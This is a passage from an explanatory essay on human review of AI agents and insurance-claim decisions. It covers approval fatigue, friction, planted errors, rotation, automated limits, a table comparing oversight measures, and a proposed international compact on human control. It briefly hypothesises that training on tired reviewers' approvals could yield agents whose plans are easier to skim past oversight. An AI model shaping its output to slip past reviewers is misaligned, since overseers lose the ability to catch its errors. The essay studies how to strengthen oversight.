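Mitchell and colleagues share Green's doubts about current oversight, but they think developers and employers could do much more to support reviewers. They describe how software agents cause "approval fatigue" by repeatedly asking for permission. Nearly every request is harmless, so the user stops reading the requests. Experienced programmers also take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests.

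Mitchell and colleagues warn that lax review could reinforce itself. Developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate their systems. If tired reviewers approve anything that is fluent and easy to skim, training may produce agents whose plans are even easier to skim, and reviewers may then check them even less closely. This hypothesis is plausible, but they offer only related evidence, such as users' preference for flattering chatbots, and don't demonstrate the whole cycle.

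Several remedies have been proposed. One is deliberate friction, which makes people think before they approve. The reviewer might have to record a decision before seeing the AI's, or say what evidence would change their mind. Another is to interrupt reviewers less often, by grouping related actions into one review and requiring approval only for important actions. Employers can limit fatigue by giving people breaks and rotating them between tasks, including between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. They can preserve skill by having people regularly work without AI. They can also choose reviewers who don't benefit from approving, and drop targets that reward speed.

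Mitchell and colleagues did not test any of these measures, and the evidence for each varies. Friction has some experimental support. In an online experiment, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that making people think before they accepted an AI's answer reduced their reliance on wrong answers more than explanations did, but participants liked the most effective designs least. Airports have long used planted errors to test baggage screeners, adding images of weapons to X-rays of harmless bags. The case for rotation and unaided practice rests largely on research into fatigue and skill loss, not on trials with people who review AI decisions. Other ideas are new, such as monitoring whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise.

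Keeping handlers in practice need not be expensive. If they settled 5% of the insurer's 200,000 claims without AI, at $3 each, it would cost $30,000 a year, a twentieth of the cost of reviewing them all. The harm to claimants may be a bigger drawback. If handlers err in 5% of claims and the AI in 2%, handlers would make 300 more mistakes than the AI in those 10,000 claims. The insurer could avoid many of these by having the handler decide first, then comparing the result with the AI's and re-examining any claim on which they disagree. This would combine unaided practice with the most thorough form of friction, and would show where handlers and the AI each make mistakes.

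Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers has drawbacks. It is workplace surveillance, and an employer could use the data to decide whom to dismiss. People also adapt to what their employer measures. A handler who knows that the insurer tracks reading time can leave a file open without reading it. Checks that use planted errors are harder to cheat, because the handler has to find the errors.

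Workers may adapt to AI agents as they use them, but without feedback on their mistakes they could just as easily adapt by approving everything. Some people think these problems will fade with experience, much as workers learned when to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for someone to assess, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise as they happen. Their second reply, that agents are changing too fast for habits to catch up, is weaker.

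### Automated limits, with people over the loop

Some security specialists think human approval is the wrong safeguard for large numbers of agents. According to TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026), from that year's Black Hat security conference, companies are expected to deploy agents by the thousands soon. If 1,000 agents each ask for 20 approvals a day and a person spends five minutes on each request, the company needs more than 200 people working eight-hour days. At 30 seconds per request, it needs about 21, but they will have little time to do more than click.

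The alternative is to give the agents automated limits and put people over the loop, where they set the limits, examine samples and investigate failures. An insurer's payment system could reject any payment above the policy's maximum, to an unknown bank account, or for damage outside the dates of cover. Fatigue doesn't affect such checks, and they cost almost nothing. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend limits on what agents may do and automated checks that need no judgment, but they want these to support human review, not replace it.

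A fixed rule catches every error it covers but no others. The insurer can write a rule against paying $60,000 on a policy with a $50,000 maximum, but not one against mistaking a burst pipe for a slow leak. A second AI could look for that kind of mistake, but it may share the first one's blind spots. Suppose fixed rules eliminate two fifths of the errors, cutting the error rate from 2% to 1.2%. Having a human review every claim is then worth only $1.20 per claim to the insurer, but each remaining error does as much harm as before and is harder to spot.

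The specialists are right about frequent, small and reversible actions. A firm can let those through, catch what it can with rules, and rely on samples and appeals for the rest, much as with selective automation. They are less convincing about rare decisions that nobody can undo, because people over the loop would discover a mistake only afterwards. Such decisions are also few enough for a person to examine each one. Decisions that are both numerous and hard to reverse, such as refusals of urgent medical care, are more difficult. For these, a firm could let AI approve quickly but require a person to make every refusal, so that reviewers spend their time where a mistake does most harm.

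### How the measures compare

| Measure | What it changes | Cost to the firm | Evidence | Ease of complying in form only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to involve a person | Freedom to drop review | High if genuine, tiny if not | Reviewers often make AI decisions worse | Very easy |
| Right to appeal to a person | Freedom to drop review of contested cases | Low | Little direct evidence | Fairly easy, by making appeals tiresome |
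| Liability for harm to others | Loss from an error | Depends on the harm | Good in theory, little tested for AI review | Hard, but a firm may escape through lack of proof or bankruptcy |
| Planted errors | Chance of catching errors | Moderate | Long use in airports, little with AI | Hard if an outsider plants them |
| Deciding before seeing the AI's answer | Chance of catching errors | High, since it saves little time | Friction reduced over-reliance in an experiment | Fairly easy, by entering a guess |
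| Rotation and practice without AI | Chance of catching errors, now and later | Moderate | Mostly indirect | Fairly easy |
| Automated limits, people over the loop | Cost of checking | Low | Reliable only for errors a rule can describe | Hard for the limits, easy for the human part |

Measures that a regulator can verify from documents alone are the easiest to fake. ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Liability and planted errors are harder to fake because they depend on results. They also work well together, because a liable firm has a reason to want good reviewers and can use planted errors to check whether it has them. Neither helps much against a catastrophe that would bankrupt the firm, so a legislature still has good reason to require human approval for decisions that could cause one, provided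 that someone tests that approval.

### An international agreement on human control

If a country imposes such measures alone, firms may move the work elsewhere, just as an insurer that keeps slow human checks may lose customers to one that doesn't. On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill.

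An agreement could remove part of the competitive pressure if enough countries signed and enforced it. But "human control" is even vaguer than "human in the loop". Ten months before Burnham's speech, Britain had made it easier for firms to decide people's cases with nobody involved. That policy is compatible with human control if control means that people set the rules, hear appeals and can switch a system off, but not if it means that a person must approve the most important decisions. The independent checks may therefore be the most useful part of the compact, if they measure how many errors people catch.
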